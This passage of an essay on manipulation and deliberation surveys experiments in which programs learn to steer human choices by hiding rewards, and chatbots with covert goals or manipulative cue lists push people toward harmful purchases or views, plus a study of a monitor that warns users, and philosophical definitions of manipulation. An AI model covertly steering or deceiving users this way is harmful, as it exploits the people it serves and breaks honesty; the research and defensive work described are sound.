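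In Mercier's view, these checks mostly serve to let new ideas in, because people need to follow a good argument before they will accept a surprising conclusion. Tiredness, distraction or a message too brief to see should therefore make people harder to persuade. Gilbert's theory that disbelief takes effort implies the opposite. Experiments by Richter and colleagues on distracted readers support Mercier's view.

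People in several of the earlier cases also had some reason for suspicion and acted on it. Hardly any hospital staff fell for the alarming message about a suspended account, and many newspaper readers refused a trial that would renew automatically.

But falling back on caution protects people only when doing nothing is safe. A subscriber too busy to think about a contract does nothing and keeps paying for it. The car buyer in *The Real Hustle* was also being cautious when he obeyed the fake policeman, and he lost his money. Mercier's argument is about whether people accept what others tell them, but a default takes effect without anyone telling them anything.

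In other cases, people had no claim they could recognize as false. StubHub's list prices were accurate and omitted only the fee. The surgeon's survival figures are true. The email about the vacation policy was a lie, but the staff knew nothing that contradicted it.

Anchoring is harder to reconcile with Mercier's view. The number from the wheel of fortune swayed people who had no reason to trust it. They knew little about African membership of the United Nations, so they had no firm opinion, but the experimenters required an answer. A buyer who has to put a price on an unfamiliar product is in a similar position.

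## Computer programs that steer human choices

A computer program can work out its own way of influencing people and adjust it after each choice they make. By contrast, a company that tests 20 versions of a web page needs people to write them, and it shows everyone in a test group the same one. Researchers have tested such programs in simple games, where the program controls little more than the timing of a reward, and in conversations, where it can bring up almost anything.

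### Practising on an imitation

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that learn to push people towards a chosen behaviour. Such a program learns by trial and error and needs far more practice than volunteers could provide, so it practised on an imitation of them. The method has three steps:

1. Volunteers do a task in its ordinary form, while nobody tries to influence them. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, trains on the records until it can predict a person's next choice from what that person has done and seen so far.
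2. A second program, the adversary, practises on this network. On each turn the adversary decides what the network will see next or whether its choice earns a reward. The adversary scores points when the network behaves as the researchers want, and gradually learns which moves score best.
3. New volunteers do the task with the adversary in control. The network follows each person's choices and passes the adversary a running summary of them.

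The adversary relied only on the network's reactions, since the researchers gave it no list of biases or theory of psychology. This is risky because the adversary may lead people into situations that never arose in the ordinary task, where the network's predictions could be wrong. Dezfouli and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using very small networks, with at most ten units.

### Hiding half the rewards

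In one task, people chose 100 times between a square on the left of a screen and one on the right. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, with the goal of making people prefer one square, the target. The researchers required it to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, because rewarding only the target would have made the task easy.

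The network had learned from 484 people, and 157 others then played against the adversary. They chose the target 70 per cent of the time, although the other square held just as many rewards.

The adversary succeeded by hiding rewards. Players saw only the result for the square they chose, so they never saw a reward placed on the other one. In simulations, the adversary typically began with a run of rewards on the target square. Once the player was choosing the target consistently, it placed rewards on the other square, where the player wouldn't see them. It then placed rewards on the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep the player choosing it and saved rewards for later. If the player chose the other square, the adversary rewarded choices of the target more often for a while. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go straight back to the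 target. With these players, the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

A standard formula called Q-learning helps to explain why hidden rewards do no good. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of what each option pays, usually picks the option with the higher estimate, and updates that estimate after seeing the result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

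Here the reward is 1 or 0, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.2, the first reward raises an estimate from 0 to 0.2, and the second raises it to 0.36. The estimate for the option not chosen doesn't change, however many rewards the learner misses there.

People don't learn exactly as Q-learners do, and each adversary adapted to the kind of learner it was trained on. The one trained on simulated Q-learners got them to choose the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but its success rate fell to 58.1 per cent against the network that imitated people. The adversary trained on that network succeeded only 55.2 per cent of the time against Q-learners.

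The players' reasoning was not obviously bad, because the target probably was the more rewarding choice in their experience. But they mistakenly treated that experience as a fair sample when the adversary was controlling it. The listeners in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment made a similar mistake when they trusted their memory of a list whose famous names someone else had picked.

### Slips of attention and a game of trust

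Another task tested whether people could hold back a response. They had to press the space bar when they saw a common signal, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The common signal appeared in 90 per cent of the 350 trials. The adversary couldn't change that share and received no information about how each person was doing, so it could influence people only by choosing the order of the signals.

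This raised the average number of errors from 9.5, when the order was random, to 11.7. People had been more likely to press the bar wrongly towards the end of the task, so the adversary put more of the rare signals there. It did not put them all at the end, presumably because people would then have had to stay alert for only a short time. The increase is modest, but the adversary could change only the order of the signals. The analysis also left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, so it gives little information about the least attentive people.

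The last task was a ten-round game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money and can send any of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. Volunteers played the investor, with each unit worth a cent, and the adversary played the trustee. To train the network, the researchers first had 232 people play with a trustee that returned random shares. People generally invested more after a generous repayment.

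One adversary learned to earn as much as possible. It began with high repayments, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75 per cent of the tripled amount to encourage them. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee had. The criminals with the fake lottery ticket also build trust before they take the money, but this program learned the tactic from its score alone.

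The researchers trained another adversary to make the two players' total earnings equal. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10, leaving both with 20. But if the investor sends only 4, equality is impossible, because the investor keeps 16 and the trustee has at most 12. This adversary therefore also made large repayments early, to encourage investments that it could then divide fairly. It left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either of the other trustees did. The same method can work for people or against them, depending on what the program is rewarded for.

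Dezfouli and colleagues regard the adversaries' strategies as drawing on something like the familiar cognitive biases, but they left the exact relationship for future research. A program of this kind can exploit a habit that no psychologist has named, in which case nobody can warn people about it. (Whether a program without intentions can manipulate anyone is a separate question.)

The experiments provide good evidence that a program can discover predictable errors and exploit them in strangers. They provide less evidence about how far it could push someone with a real preference, because players had no reason to prefer one square to the other and only cents were at stake.

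### Formal models against a hunch

The two-squares task and the records of the 484 players came from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). "Choice architecture" is the economist Richard Thaler's term for using psychological principles to arrange choices, and nudges are its best-known product. Dan and Loewenstein use "choice engineering" for doing the same with mathematical models that predict how much each change will matter, and they wanted to know which approach works better.

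Someone who relies on psychological principles might recall that first impressions are powerful, and so put all 25 of the target's rewards at the start and all 25 of the other option's at the end. An engineer would use a model of how people learn to search for the best arrangement. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible arrangements, the square of the number of ways to pick 25 trials out of 100. Dan and Loewenstein compared the two approaches on simulated Q-learners.

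| Basis for placing the rewards | Target chosen, rewards fixed in advance | Target chosen, rewards adjusted after each choice |
|---|---|---|
| First impressions | 55% | not tested |
| Correct model of the learner | 64% | 70% |
| Wrong model of the learner | 53% | 52% |

The engineer wins easily with the correct model but does worse than the simple rule of thumb with the wrong one. Nobody has a fully correct model of how people learn, so Dan and Loewenstein invited researchers to submit reward schedules, based on models or intuition, for a competition with human players.

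*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a program based on a hunch that people are attracted to patterns. The program at first rewarded every second choice of the target option, then gradually lengthened the interval to every fifth choice so that players could keep discovering new patterns. If a player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target. The program placed rewards on the other option mainly when the player seemed committed to the target, and left the rest for the final trials.

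The competition had 3,521 players, each facing one schedule. The team entered two slightly different versions of its program, and both beat every other entry. Players chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time on average, almost exactly the rate that Dezfouli and colleagues achieved with a trained network, though that network faced a different group of people. The result suggests that a good hunch, written into a program that responds to each player, can work as well as a network trained on data from hundreds of people. One winning entry doesn't show whether models or intuition work better in general.

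Players facing the winning program earned about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28, compared with 24.6 for the others. Players were paid for each reward, so the biased players did worse by their own standard. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues can't say what attracted these players, who may have liked the regularity itself, being able to predict the next reward, or a feeling of control.

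### Chatbots with a hidden goal

A chatbot has many more ways to influence someone than a program that places rewards, which makes it harder to tell what worked. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss imaginary decisions with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Some considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

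Every problem had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that resembled an online scam, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but a subscription that cost more in the long run. Participants rated all four options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

One version of the chatbot had instructions to help the user. Another had a hidden goal. Under its instructions, it earned 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and nothing for the good one. A third version had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

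| Change after the conversation | Helpful chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

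(The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8 per cent with the helpful chatbot and 62.3 per cent with the hidden goal.)

The list of strategies made no clear difference to what people chose. As in the games, a goal was apparently enough for the program to steer them. However, even the chatbot without the list had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. It also had the results of each participant's personality test and instructions to consider the weaknesses associated with those results.

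The comparison may also overstate the effect of the hidden goal. Nobody made the decisions without a chatbot, so the gap of 33 percentage points for purchases is the difference between a chatbot that gave good advice and one with a hidden goal. The products also had no names or brands, so participants had little besides the short descriptions to check the advice against.

For the same reason, it is hard to say whether the chatbot exploited a bias. People often do well to follow an adviser who seems to know more than they do, and they can wrongly trust a lying adviser without using any particular mental shortcut. When the chatbot had the list of strategies, it relied on making the user feel good in 30 per cent of its replies about purchases and 46 per cent of those about emotional problems. It rarely created urgency. But the experiment did not test the strategies separately.

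In the purchase problems, 13.2 per cent of people who talked to the chatbot with a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 28.9 per cent of those whose chatbot also had the list. The two groups still switched to harmful options at nearly the same rate.

### More manipulation, much the same result

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested, in a much larger experiment, whether manipulative tactics make a chatbot more effective. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read cards with one-sided arguments, and the rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side.

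The chatbot had a covert goal in every conversation. One version had instructions to pursue that goal with specific manipulative cues. The other version's instructions did not mention such cues and prohibited it from deceiving people or inventing facts.

Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. They could then act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. These choices were more realistic than ratings alone because participants believed real money was involved. The table lists the statistically significant differences.

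| Subject | Compared with the cards | Compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chatbots strengthened more opinions, reversed more opinions and led more people to sign a petition | No difference |
| Investments | Both strengthened more opinions, reversed more opinions and led more people to invest a bonus | Instructions to manipulate strengthened more opinions |
| Supplements | The chatbot told to manipulate reversed more opinions; the other strengthened fewer | Instructions to manipulate reversed more opinions |

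Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the chatbot told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the other chatbot. However, the first chatbot did not change significantly more minds about policy than the second.

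Appeals to fear or guilt were more common in conversations that failed to persuade, while attacks on other people or groups and remarks that cast doubt on the person's surroundings were more common in those that succeeded. If some cues hinder persuasion and others help it, the total number of cues will predict success poorly.

Fear and guilt may well have put people off, and alarming phishing emails did badly in San Diego too. But the chatbot may also have used guilt because it was already failing to persuade people. Akbulut and colleagues did not assign cues at random, so their data can't separate these explanations. With so many comparisons, a few correlations may also be due to chance.

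The comparison with the cards has a different weakness, because a chatbot can answer questions and people who discussed an investment with it may simply have understood it better. Akbulut and colleagues therefore use the term "persuasive efficacy", which covers both honest and dishonest influence. Their eight cues also leave out anchors, frames and the selective use of true facts, so a reply with none of the eight could still exploit a bias.

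The results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

### A flood of facts

If pressure and guilt explain so little of chatbots' persuasiveness, other factors must explain the rest. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined such factors in conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

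Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots gained little persuasive power from tailoring their arguments to each listener, the method many people expect them to use and the one Cambridge Analytica advertised. They tested several approaches, from telling the model what the person already thought to training it on details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, and no approach added more than one point.

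The model's instructions mattered more. When the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible, it moved opinions by 8.3 points. When it was told to focus on facts and evidence, it moved them by 10.6 points, the most of any strategy. Two techniques from persuasion research, appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing (which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories), did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

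Across the strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than ten otherwise. But another model, which checked the claims, rated 62 per cent of them accurate under that instruction, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

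False claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims probably runs out of good ones.

It is less clear whether people were persuaded by the content of the claims or by their number. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes, which is too short to check 25 claims. Some participants may have weighed the evidence as well as they could, while others may have used the shortcut of assuming that a case with so many facts behind it is probably strong. The figures would be the same either way. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found in *When AI Persuades* that people trusted an AI's wrong answers almost as much as its right ones when the answers came with persuasive explanations, especially ones that resembled an expert's.

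Part of Hackenburg and colleagues' research resembles the games with an adversary. They trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With two freely available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points. It made a small model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as a leading commercial model of the time.

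The replies it selected contained only about one extra factual claim per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that accounts for a small part of the gain. Most of the gain probably came from some other quality of the replies, and, as with Dezfouli's adversaries, nobody had to know what that quality was to use it.

A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate change in their opinions remained. But the participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long political discussion with a chatbot in their own time. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact has almost no effect on votes, which is another reason for caution, although votes are harder to shift than opinions about a single policy.

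Newer models have since overtaken all those in these experiments, so the effect sizes may be out of date. A model's size is a poor guide to how persuasive it will be. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain in persuasiveness of about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The more persuasive version was also considerably less accurate.

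### A dog that barks at chatbots

Telling people that a chatbot has a commercial motive may not protect them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products. "Sponsored" labels did not significantly weaken the chatbot's influence. In another experiment, people who recognised the steering still often chose the promoted product.

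Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a warning that appeared at the moment a chatbot tried to manipulate the user. They asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Each conversation contained five scripted attempts at manipulation. In one, the chatbot praised one hotel as "a boutique gem" and described the alternative in one plain sentence, although the favoured hotel had lower ratings and cost more, which participants could check by following links. In others, it flattered the user before making a suggestion, or claimed to have human memories.

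A separate program monitored the conversation. For some participants, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked whenever the program detected manipulation, and a message named the suspected tactic and invited them to think about it. Others got the same warnings but also had to write a reply before they could continue. Two more groups read about the tactics beforehand and got no warnings during the chat. One of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message.

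| Protection | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Warning during the conversation | 53.7% |
| Warning with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

The simple warning made a statistically significant difference, but the warning that required a reply and both forms of advance briefing did not. Having to reply may have annoyed people or distracted them from the decision, but with about 30 people in each group, the difference between the two warnings could be due to chance.

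Participants could also flag any message they considered manipulative, but 80 per cent flagged none of the scripted attempts. Those who saw warnings did not flag significantly more than the rest. Participants flagged flattery only 4 per cent of the time and followed the suggestions that came with it 77 per cent of the time.

The simple warning changed what people did without making them noticeably better at identifying manipulation. It may have prompted them to look at the suggestion again. They may also have taken the bark as a hint to refuse, much as people take a default as a recommendation. If so, the protection depends on the program's accuracy, and false alarms would turn people away from sound advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which mistaken warnings from a fact-checking device had this effect.

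The participants were planning an imaginary trip, so following a bad suggestion had no consequences for them. They might have checked a hotel's ratings if they had been paying for it. The warnings also had the advantage of being new, because the experiment lasted for only two conversations and people tend to stop noticing warnings they see often.

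## Whether these influences bypass deliberation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues meant their cartoon dog to make people stop and think. Many writers on manipulation share the assumption behind it, that such influence works by going round deliberation. As an argument, the assumption has four steps:

1. People often judge by a cue that usually tracks what they want to know.
2. Other people can produce the cue without the thing it tracks.
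3. Deliberation often fails to check the cue.
4. So other people can steer choices without deliberation.

An invented "was" price illustrates all four steps. A former price is usually some evidence of value, a shop can print one it never charged, few customers check, and more people buy the product. But the third step is only partly right, and the fourth is ambiguous.

### Good rules in rigged settings

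The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, whose research programme studies "ecological rationality", strongly defends the first step. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022) explain in *Studies in Ecological Rationality* that, in this view, a heuristic succeeds when it fits the environment where people use it, and is neither rational nor irrational in itself. Ignoring information can even improve a judgment. In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that weighting all evidence equally sometimes predicts better than using carefully estimated weights, presumably because the estimated weights also reflect chance patterns in the data used to calculate them.

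Gigerenzer accepts that other people can make a good rule of thumb fail. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), he criticizes advocates of nudges for blaming society's problems on the individual mind and overlooking institutions that steer people in order to take advantage of them. On this view, a customer who trusts a shop's invented "was" price is following a sensible rule that the shop has exploited.

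People also learn what a cue is worth from the examples they meet, which gives the second step another route. Large prizes are usually unlikely, partly because many people compete for them. Someone who knows only what a gamble costs and what it pays can therefore guess the chance of winning as

chance = cost ÷ (cost + winnings)

so that a $2 ticket with a $98 prize should win about 2 per cent of the time. Hertwig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people put prices on a series of gambles. For some participants large payoffs came with low chances of winning, and for others with high ones. Nobody mentioned the pattern or gave any feedback. Later, participants could choose a gamble with a high payoff and an unknown chance of winning. Those who had seen large payoffs go with high chances took it about three times in five, and those who had seen the opposite about once in five.

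This is good evidence that people adapt to their surroundings, but it also means whoever controls the examples can teach a false lesson. The trustee program that began with generous repayments misled its investors this way.

### Catching a ball and catching a liar

The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that people can cope with opponents by using simple rules. "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another," he wrote in 2003. Unlike a ball, a liar can work out how the other person makes decisions and adapt.

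In *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig test this worry with computer simulations. Two players each choose an action at the same time, only once, and each player's payoff depends on both choices. Players who follow a popular rule called Level-1 ignore their opponent's payoffs and pick the action with the best average payoff for themselves. In an example from the paper, the first player chooses Up, Middle or Down, and the second chooses Left, Centre or Right. The table shows the first player's payoffs.

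| First player's choice | If the second picks Left | If the second picks Centre | If the second picks Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 58 | 32 | 94 | 61.3 |
| Middle | 34 | 23 | 37 | 31.3 |
| Down | 70 | 41 | 23 | 44.7 |

Up has the highest average payoff, so a first player who follows Level-1 picks it. The second player has different payoffs and would pick Left under the same rule, in which case the two earn 58 and 57. But a second player who knows that the first follows Level-1 will expect Up and choose Centre, earning 89 and leaving the first with 32. This is a simple example of Sterelny's worry, since following a known rule makes a player predictable.

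One game can't show how often this happens. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig had ten strategies play one another in 969 kinds of environment, with 25,000 random games in each. The players had between 2 and 20 actions, their interests conflicted, coincided or were unrelated, and up to 80 per cent of the payoffs were missing. Averaged over all these environments, Level-1 did better than the Nash equilibrium strategy, the standard solution in game theory, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. The Nash strategy is only sure to be a best reply if the opponent also follows it, and a single wrong guess about a missing payoff can change its recommendation. (It also had to choose at random in games where it gave no definite answer, which explains some of its poor results.)

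Simple rules had weaknesses. When the players' interests conflicted and Level-1 faced its worst possible opponent, it did worse than an even simpler and more cautious rule, which picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. A rule for maximising the two players' combined earnings did best when their interests coincided, but certain opponents could exploit it.

These results refute the general claim that simple rules fail against opponents. They are less reassuring about shops, because no player in the simulations could design the game. Payoffs went missing at random, so a player could estimate them fairly from the visible ones, whereas StubHub's missing fee always made a ticket look cheaper than it was. Simple rules may cope well with an opponent who only chooses moves, but much worse with one who also controls what the player sees, as the adversary that hid half the rewards did.

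### A doubt that people feel and ignore

The third step, that deliberation often fails to check, fits the usual account of the bat-and-ball problem, in which people who answer 10 cents never notice anything wrong. The psychologist Wim De Neys disputes this account. In 2013, De Neys, Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé gave people both the original problem and an easy version, in which a magazine and a banana together cost $2.90 and the magazine costs $2. People who wrongly answered 10 cents to the original were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the easy version.

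De Neys concludes that people have intuitions about simple arithmetic and logic as well as about the tempting answer, and that they sense when the two conflict. If so, people do begin to check the tempting answer, but many go no further. Someone designing a misleading form then has to ease people's doubt as well as offer a tempting answer, and a button marked "recommended" might do both.

Encouraging people to follow up on the doubt does not always help. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick (2023) report 59 studies, most of them on the bat-and-ball problem, with more than 72,000 participants. Many people stood by their first answer even when the researchers showed them arithmetic that contradicted it. If they read the arithmetic, this is hard to describe as a failure to deliberate.

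People also need to know something that contradicts the wrong answer before they can sense a conflict. De Neys's participants all knew how to add. A shopper who sees that a jacket "was €120" usually has no idea what it cost last month, and the hospital staff had no memory of the real vacation policy to compare with the false one. De Neys's evidence therefore weakens the third step for errors that people could correct from what they already know, but not for many planted cues. Mercier's argument that people are hard to fool has the same limit.

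### Four questions instead of two systems

The third and fourth steps treat deliberation as either present or absent, which makes them sound simpler than they are. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argue against this view in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). They point out that whether a person is aware of a mental process, whether they intend it, whether it takes effort, and whether they can stop it are separate questions. Bargh also ran the experiment on old-age words and walking speed, but this argument doesn't depend on it.

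A mental process can be conscious or unconscious, intended or unintended, effortful or effortless, and controllable or uncontrollable, which makes 16 possible combinations. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that nobody has shown that mental processes cluster in just two of them. The popular picture of two systems assumes that they do, so that whatever is unconscious is also unintended, effortless and uncontrollable. A skilled typist, for instance, intends to write a word and can stop at any moment, but makes little effort and may be unable to say which finger hit which key.

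Evans and Stanovich can partly defend themselves, because their definition rests mainly on working memory and doesn't require the other features to occur together. But even they can't conclude that someone didn't think just because that person was unaware of an influence.

The people in the earlier cases differed in whether they were aware of the influence and whether they deliberated. The estate agents in Tucson knew the listing price and thought about their valuations, but most of them apparently denied that the price had influenced them. The car buyer knew exactly who was keeping him in his chair. Someone who has forgotten a subscription is neither aware of an influence nor deliberating. Anyone trying to protect these people would need to know these differences, which are lost if all of them are described as "steered without deliberation."

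### Nudges as a way of giving reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy has a different objection to the fourth step. In an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, he argues that supporters and opponents of nudges both mistakenly think that real reasoning happens only in slow, conscious thought, and so conclude that a nudge must bypass it. Supporters, who once included Levy, then say that this is unavoidable, while opponents say that it is disrespectful.

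Levy now counts any mental process as reasoning if it responds to information in a way that matches how strong a reason that information actually provides. *Nudges in a post-truth world* offers a similar test, which is whether a process regularly and reliably supports better deliberation, even if only on the kind of problem it evolved for. Treating a default pension contribution as a recommendation passes, since a default often is one. So does jumping away from a long thin object without waiting to see whether it is a snake. This is why Levy's paper *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* is subtitled "nudging is giving reasons".

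Levy adds that people sometimes reach better answers without conscious thought. Expert handball players choose worse moves when they have time to think, and people predict basketball results less accurately when asked to consider their reasons. Arguments can also mislead people who do deliberate. Many accept that if all elephants have big ears and Dumbo has big ears, Dumbo must be an elephant. The conclusion is true, but the same reasoning would show that a big-eared rabbit is an elephant. Levy considers an influence manipulative when someone feeds misleading information to a mental process, whether that process is fast or slow.

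This dispute is partly about words. If deliberation means consciously weighing reasons, as it does here, then an employee who accepts the default without thinking about it has not deliberated, and the fourth step is true. But people often infer from that step that such influence also bypasses *reason*, and Levy's argument defeats this stronger conclusion.

His account works well for a listing price or a frame, which can carry real information, but badly for the wheel of fortune, where the number was no reason for any estimate, and for a forgotten subscription, where the customer isn't responding to information at all. Levy can reply that people are still reasoning when somebody gives them bad information. That is fair, but a shop that prints an invented price gives its customers something that only looks like a reason.

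### Making use of a person's reasoning

Massimo Renzo, another philosopher, goes further and holds that manipulators need their victims to reason. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), describes Renzo's view that manipulators deliberately interfere with a person's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that the person does the wrong thing, or the right thing for a wrong reason. They do this by exploiting the person's practical agency, the ability to act on reasons, which stays intact.

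StubHub's experiment fits this description well, whatever the company intended. Visitors who saw list prices could compare rows, weigh the view against the cost and set a budget. Comparing more carefully would not have protected them, because the prices left out the fee. People who talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal had at least ten turns to think about their options, and many still switched to a harmful one. In both cases, the influence worked through the person's deliberation.

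Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that a nudged person may be reasoning well, because many of the heuristics that nudges rely on are good rules that people can drop when they see a better way to reason. This is also worrying, because a designer can count on people to guide themselves towards the designer's ends.

Renzo's view explains why ability so often gives little protection, which the bypass argument makes puzzling. Experienced physicians were as susceptible to framing as patients, and people who were better at detecting implied meanings were more affected by loaded sentences. If the influence works through a skill, having more of the skill may not help. The view does not easily explain cases in which the person's reasoning plays no part. The program that rearranged circles and triangles to produce more slips of attention did not exploit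 anyone's ability to act on reasons, and neither does a firm that earns its money from customers who have forgotten about it.

So the fourth step is true of some cases and a poor description of many others.

### Defaults that announce themselves

An influence that depends on escaping notice should stop working once it is announced. *Models of Cognition and Their Applications in Behavioral Economics* raises the possibility that some nudges work because people needn't be aware of them. But it also describes a study in which two nudges helped cut food waste among restaurant customers by 20 per cent. One was a slightly smaller plate, which few people would notice, and the other was an open message telling customers they were welcome to return to the buffet.

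Experiments on defaults test this more directly. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein, Cindy Bryce, David Hagmann and Sachin Rajpal asked people to fill in an imaginary advance directive, a document that records which treatment someone would want if they became too ill to say. The default favoured comfort on some forms and prolonging life on others. The researchers told some participants about the defaults before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them choose again. The default still influenced choices in both groups.

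Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) found much the same in a laboratory experiment with real money. Participants could give some of their money to reduce carbon emissions, and a default amount increased what they gave. Telling them that the default might influence them, what it was for, or both did not significantly change how much they gave.

Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar (2016) also found that defaults still influenced people's choices after disclosure. Getting people to spell out their preferences reduced this effect more than disclosure did. This makes sense if people who know about an influence still can't tell how much it has affected them. Someone who has already spelled out what they want can compare the default with that.

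These experiments show that a default can work without being hidden. Openness could still matter when people have more reason to resist than these participants did. Few people have firm views about an imaginary medical form, and people may be happy for a default to steer them toward a good cause. The newspaper's readers faced a real bill, and many turned down the auto-renewing trial when they could read its terms.

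The effect of disclosure also depends on what is disclosed. Disclosing a missing fact can remove an error, but disclosing an influence often leaves it in place. People who are told that a default may influence them learn something about their own minds but may not know what to do with it, whereas people who are told that a ticket costs $115 instead of $100 can simply use the correct figure. Shoppers who saw "sponsored" labels on a chatbot's suggestions were told about an influence, while StubHub visitors who saw full prices from the start were given the fact they needed.

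### Three definitions of manipulation

The announced default also makes trouble for one definition of manipulation. Philosophers and lawyers generally agree that manipulation is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, but they disagree about what it is. Three definitions take different views of deliberation:

- For the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge* with Richard Thaler, an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The words come from Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*.
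- Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. People are not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it.
- Noggle (2025) defines it as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation or too much attention to something unimportant. It may also be a choice that the person makes against their own better judgment.

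The table applies them to three cases. The verdicts are one reasonable reading, and supporters of each definition might dispute some of them.

| Case | Sunstein | Susser and colleagues | Noggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends press a teenager to smoke | Unclear | No | Yes, if the teenager gives in against their own judgment |
| A cigarette packet shows a diseased lung | To some degree | No | No, if the fear suits the danger |
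| A website shows a compulsory fee only at the checkout | Probably | Probably | Yes, if buyers misjudge the price |

Peer pressure is the hardest case for Susser and colleagues, because a teenager under pressure knows who is applying it and what they want, yet most people would call it manipulation. Sunstein's definition gives no clear answer, since the teenager may think carefully about losing friends. Noggle's definition counts this as manipulation only if giving in is a mistake by the teenager's own standards. It is not a mistake for a teenager who really cares more about the friends than about the risk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this part of Noggle's theory will convince people.

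The picture of a diseased lung may give smokers no new information. It works by frightening them, so it engages deliberation less than a table of death rates would and is at least somewhat manipulative by Sunstein's definition. But if a smoker knows the death rates and feels nothing about them, a picture that produces a fear matching the danger has corrected a mistake, on Noggle's account. An influence that doesn't appeal to deliberation can therefore leave someone better able to deliberate.

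The hidden fee comes closest to satisfying all three. Sunstein's 2025 book *Manipulation* gives the example of a beach hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and then adds $90 in compulsory fees. It also treats a very similar case, a $199 air ticket that really costs $299, as deception, so the boundary between manipulation and deception is thin. The fee is harder to fit to Susser and colleagues' account because it does appear in the end. Its effect on the choice of seat stays hidden, though, and buyers could hardly discover that effect without seeing how they would have chosen at full prices.

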